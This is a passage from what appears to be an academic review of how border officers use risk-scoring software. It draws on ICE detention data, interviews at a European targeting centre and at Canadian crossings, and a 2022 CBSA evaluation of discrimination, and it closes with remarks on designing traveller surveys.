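For comparison, Dekkers and colleagues analysed US records from a tool that recommends whether Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) should detain people already in its custody. ICE had stored each recommendation together with the outcome. However, detention is a different decision from a referral at the border, and the 585 cases all come from the Baltimore area between March and July 2013.

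| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Staff agreed | Staff were milder | Staff were harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release under supervision | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Detain, with bond possible | 110 | 48 | 20 | 42 |
| Detain | 346 | 311 | 35 | 0 |
| None, supervisor decides | 124 | – | – | – |

Staff departed from 101 of the tool's 461 recommendations (21.9 percent), and in another 124 cases (21.2 percent of all 585) the tool made no recommendation. Together, 225 of the 585 decisions, or 38.5 percent, did not rest on a recommendation. Dekkers and colleagues give 43.1 percent because they add the two percentages, although the first is a share of 461 cases and the second a share of 585.

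That is still a lot of independence, but it varied with the advice. Staff followed the advice to detain without bond nine times in ten, and the intermediate advice less than half the time. When they departed from the intermediate advice, they were about twice as likely to choose a harsher outcome as a milder one. Fear of blame for a release that goes wrong could explain this. But American law makes detention compulsory for some people, so staff may have had no choice in some of these cases.

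### Analysts who say they do not decide

The Dutch study left out the officer who checked the camera's matches. Hall (2017), in *Decisions at the data border*, interviewed 25 people who do similar work with passenger data at a European targeting centre. She had to keep the centre's identity secret. She could not watch the staff at work, so her evidence is limited to what they chose to tell her.

Before passengers arrive, staff review the matches that software finds between them and watchlists or risk profiles. One analyst said the system rated matches from 91 to 100, but that 91 really meant no match and even some matches rated 100 were wrong. Another had that day rejected a match for a Mohammed Ali born on 1 January 1990. There was good reason for doubt, because the name is common and officials often record 1 January for people who do not know their birthday. The analyst's other reason,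 that the wanted man was Afghan and an Afghan would not want to fly to northern Iraq, was much weaker.

Analysts who checked profile matches tried to imagine the trip that the data described. One said that a frequent passenger on cheap flights to the Mediterranean might be smuggling cigarettes, but might also be a golfer or live abroad.

The analysts make judgements about individual people, but several denied that they made decisions. A senior analyst described the job as "giving somebody else [my] decision for them to make a decision". Another thought junior colleagues should not make decisions at all. Some analysts had been immigration officers and missed the choices they had at the border, such as letting someone leave voluntarily instead of detaining them.

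The analysts' description fits the matches they forward to officers at the airport better than the ones they reject. The officers presumably never hear about a rejected match, so the analyst's decision is final for that passenger.

According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Martin Bolduc, a senior official at the Canada Border Services Agency, told the parliamentary committee on public accounts that when he started on the front line 25 years earlier, he had no system to support him. Officers still talk to people, he said, but now "the risk assessment is done well in advance". He was speaking for his agency, in a parliament that ended in 2015.

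In Bolduc's account, the assessment comes before the officer talks to the traveller, but Hall's analysts, who do such assessments, thought the decision was made at the border. They worked in different countries, and neither account traces a single flag from the analyst to the booth. But if people at both ends of one system think this way, a traveller can be sent to a second-line check without anyone feeling that they made that choice.

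### Blaming the computer

Kalman (2015), in *Don't Blame Me, It's Just the Computer Telling Me To Do This*, describes officers who had to carry out a referral and explain it to the traveller in person. He spent more than a year in 2012 and 2013 around the crossing at Cornwall, Ontario, where he interviewed travellers and serving and retired officers. He also crossed the border over 500 times. Most travellers there live in Akwesasne, a Mohawk community that straddles the border, and meet the same officers repeatedly.

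Officers at Cornwall understood discretion mainly as the freedom not to act, for example not to fine or detain someone. Computer-generated referrals took away some of that freedom. If officers did not follow a referral, the system logged it, and they could face a rebuke or lose their jobs. Under the Dutch arrangement, by contrast, officers could ignore a flag and the force could not easily tell.

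Officers could now blame the computer for a search. Kalman calls this "face work", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for keeping up a consistent and positive image of oneself in front of others. It lets an officer still seem reasonable to a driver who will be back tomorrow. Kalman regards deciding whether and how to say this as a new kind of discretion.

A traveller who is told that "the computer" selected them learns that software may have been involved, which is more than the law usually requires the officer to reveal. The traveller cannot check this, though, because an officer acting on a private suspicion could say the same. "The computer" could also refer to a random selection or a database alert rather than a risk score.

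The title of Kalman's paper comes from a human rights case in which Fallan Davis, a young Mohawk woman, accused the border agency of discriminating against her because of her age, sex and race. Kalman found officers more open about their methods in court than in interviews, and one retired officer told him that court was the only place where "you tell the truth".

Kalman borrows the phrase "paradox of discretion" from the sociologist Karine Côté-Boucher. It describes how Canadian officers have gained guns and powers of arrest since the 1990s but have less freedom in using their powers. Much of Côté-Boucher's evidence comes from border work other than checking travellers. *The Micro-Politics of Border Control* (2013) stud 
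ies officers who process trucks and goods, and her later book *Border Frictions* combines interviews with officers and fieldwork near land crossings. Her findings do not transfer directly to travellers, because officers can clear many loads from the paperwork, whereas they can question a traveller.

*Of “old” and “new” ways* (2017) describes how officers use differences between generations to make sense of changes in their work. This is a reason to treat what veterans say about lost freedom with some caution. Only veterans can compare the job before and after the databases, but they may remember the old job as better than it was.

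In *Border security meets black mirror*, Lalonde (2021) goes further than Kalman. He interviewed officers and travellers around Windsor, Ontario, and concluded that database information was replacing officers' own decisions. He warns that officers could become unable to ask questions or notice signs for themselves. In his dissertation, he also reports that officers receive very little formal training in dealing with people at the front line. If so, they may have trouble adding what the software lacks.

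### Which mistakes cause trouble

None of these researchers asked officers directly whether they would rather stop an innocent traveller than miss a guilty one. The nearest evidence is that Hall's analysts feared mishandling a match more than overlooking a suspect. One thought that staff who missed something entirely would "get away with it", but that anyone who noticed it and handled it wrongly would be in serious trouble.

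This makes sense for someone who expects to be judged by the records, which show when an analyst opened a match and handled it wrongly but usually don't show a suspect whom nobody noticed. Cornwall's officers had a similar reason to carry out a computer-generated referral. In both places, following the procedure was the safest course, whether or not the suspicion was sound. An officer might therefore refer a flagged traveller whom they would readily have admitted without the flag, even if they didn't believe the flag was right.

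Officers also had reasons, mostly unrelated to discipline, to avoid stopping innocent people. At Cornwall, a needless search could spoil relations with someone the officer would meet again. In the Netherlands, the law limited checks on each motorway to six hours a day and 90 hours a month, so checking a family going on holiday left less time for other vehicles. An airport officer who will never see Daniela again has less reason to avoid delaying her.

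### What Canadian officers told their employer

CBSA's 2022 evaluation of how it processes different groups of travellers includes a much larger survey of staff. Of 922 front-line respondents, 227 said they had directly seen a colleague discriminate against a traveller in the previous two years. Of those 227, 162 cited race as a factor and 173 cited national or ethnic origin, with many citing both.

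That a quarter of respondents reported witnessing discrimination does not mean that a quarter of officers discriminate, because several respondents may have witnessed the same incident and one officer may be responsible for many incidents. The figure itself will be too high if staff who had seen discrimination were more likely to answer, or too low if some feared that their employer could identify them.

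Ninety-four of the 227 did not report what they saw. Some feared reprisals, and some believed a colleague could defend the behaviour by citing a "multiplicity of risk indicators". Only 36 said they had reported it, and nine of those said nobody took the report seriously or acted on it.

The remark about indicators is the best evidence in these studies that officers can use official signs of risk to justify a suspicion they already have. The survey did not ask about risk scores, but a flag would give such an officer another reason to cite, and it would look more neutral than a hunch. Experiments on selective adherence suggest that some officers would use a flag this way without realising it.

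The evaluators also grouped passengers by the average income of their country of citizenship, then compared the targeting centre's selections with referrals by officers who patrol the airport or stand at control points. Between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 fiscal years, the centre's contraband targets matched the mix of arriving passengers more closely than the officers' referrals did. This somewhat favours selection before arrival, although a selection that matches the mix of passengers can still be a poor one if smuggling rates differ between groups.

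The agency blacked out every figure in that table, so readers cannot see how large the difference was. It also blacked out the referral rates by continent, gender and income group. According to one passage, less than 1 percent of examinations of citizens of an unnamed country led to anything. The evaluators apparently could not explain why officers referred these people as often as they did, but the agency blacked out the group's referral rate too.

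Even the full figures would be limited evidence. CBSA calls its results "indicative only" because staff recorded the data inconsistently. The evaluation also mainly covers customs checks at airports and leaves out immigration enforcement, so it provides little information about refusals.

To isolate officers' own judgement, the evaluators left out mandatory referrals and those that began at a self-service kiosk. Officially, an officer makes the final decision after reading the kiosk's receipt. But kiosks select people differently, mostly because of inconsistent answers in their declarations, and the evaluators did not count these referrals as the officer's own choice.

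### What travellers notice

In Lalonde's interviews around Windsor, travellers and officers agreed that a traveller's own account counted for less and less compared with what the databases contained. Their agreement makes the claim somewhat more credible, because the two groups have different reasons to complain. But these travellers lived and worked near the border, so they could notice a change over many crossings, while someone who flies abroad every other year has few crossings to compare.

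At Akwesasne, travellers judged officers largely by their manner. Many regard the border as an affront to Mohawk sovereignty, and some refuse to show documents unless an officer explicitly asks. But Kalman found that people put up with questions far more willingly if they felt the officer was polite. A Mohawk chief recalled that American officers used to greet people by name and ask after their families, and that nobody minded saying where they were going. Residents also posted messages online, such as "jerk in lane three", to warn each other about unpopular officers.

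Politeness matters, but it can hide unfair selection. Travellers referred because of a bad indicator may still be satisfied if the officer is friendly, and a rude officer may make travellers feel discriminated against even when there was a good reason to refer them. In the Canadian evaluation, 71 of 633 airport complaints concerned unfair or disrespectful treatment based on race or origin, but this count is also an unreliable measure of unfair selection because travellers can complain only about what they notice.

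Travellers can form a reasonable opinion of an e-gate because they know whether it opened and how long the queue was. A risk score is harder to notice, so they may approve of automated checks without knowing that software scored them before they left home. Heavy use of kiosks does not show public approval, since many airports leave people little choice.

We found no survey of travellers' views on risk scores separate from their views on gates and kiosks, though one may exist. For such a survey to be useful, researchers would need to explain what a score is before asking about it, and ask people who had been in a second-line check what reason they were given. They would also need to report those people's answers separately, because a small group has little effect on the overall result. Suppose officers refer 40 of 1,000 arriving travellers to a second-line check, and 90 percent of the others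 but only a quarter of those 40 call their treatment fair. The overall result would be 87.4 percent, and it would fall only to 86.4 percent if none of the 40 thought their treatment fair.

That sample would exclude people whom officers turned back, because they never reach the arrivals hall. Interviews with people who live near a crossing also over-represent those who keep getting through. To learn what people were told when they withdrew an application to enter Canada, and whether they understood that withdrawing was a choice, researchers would probably have to ask for their contact details before they leave and interview them once they are home.
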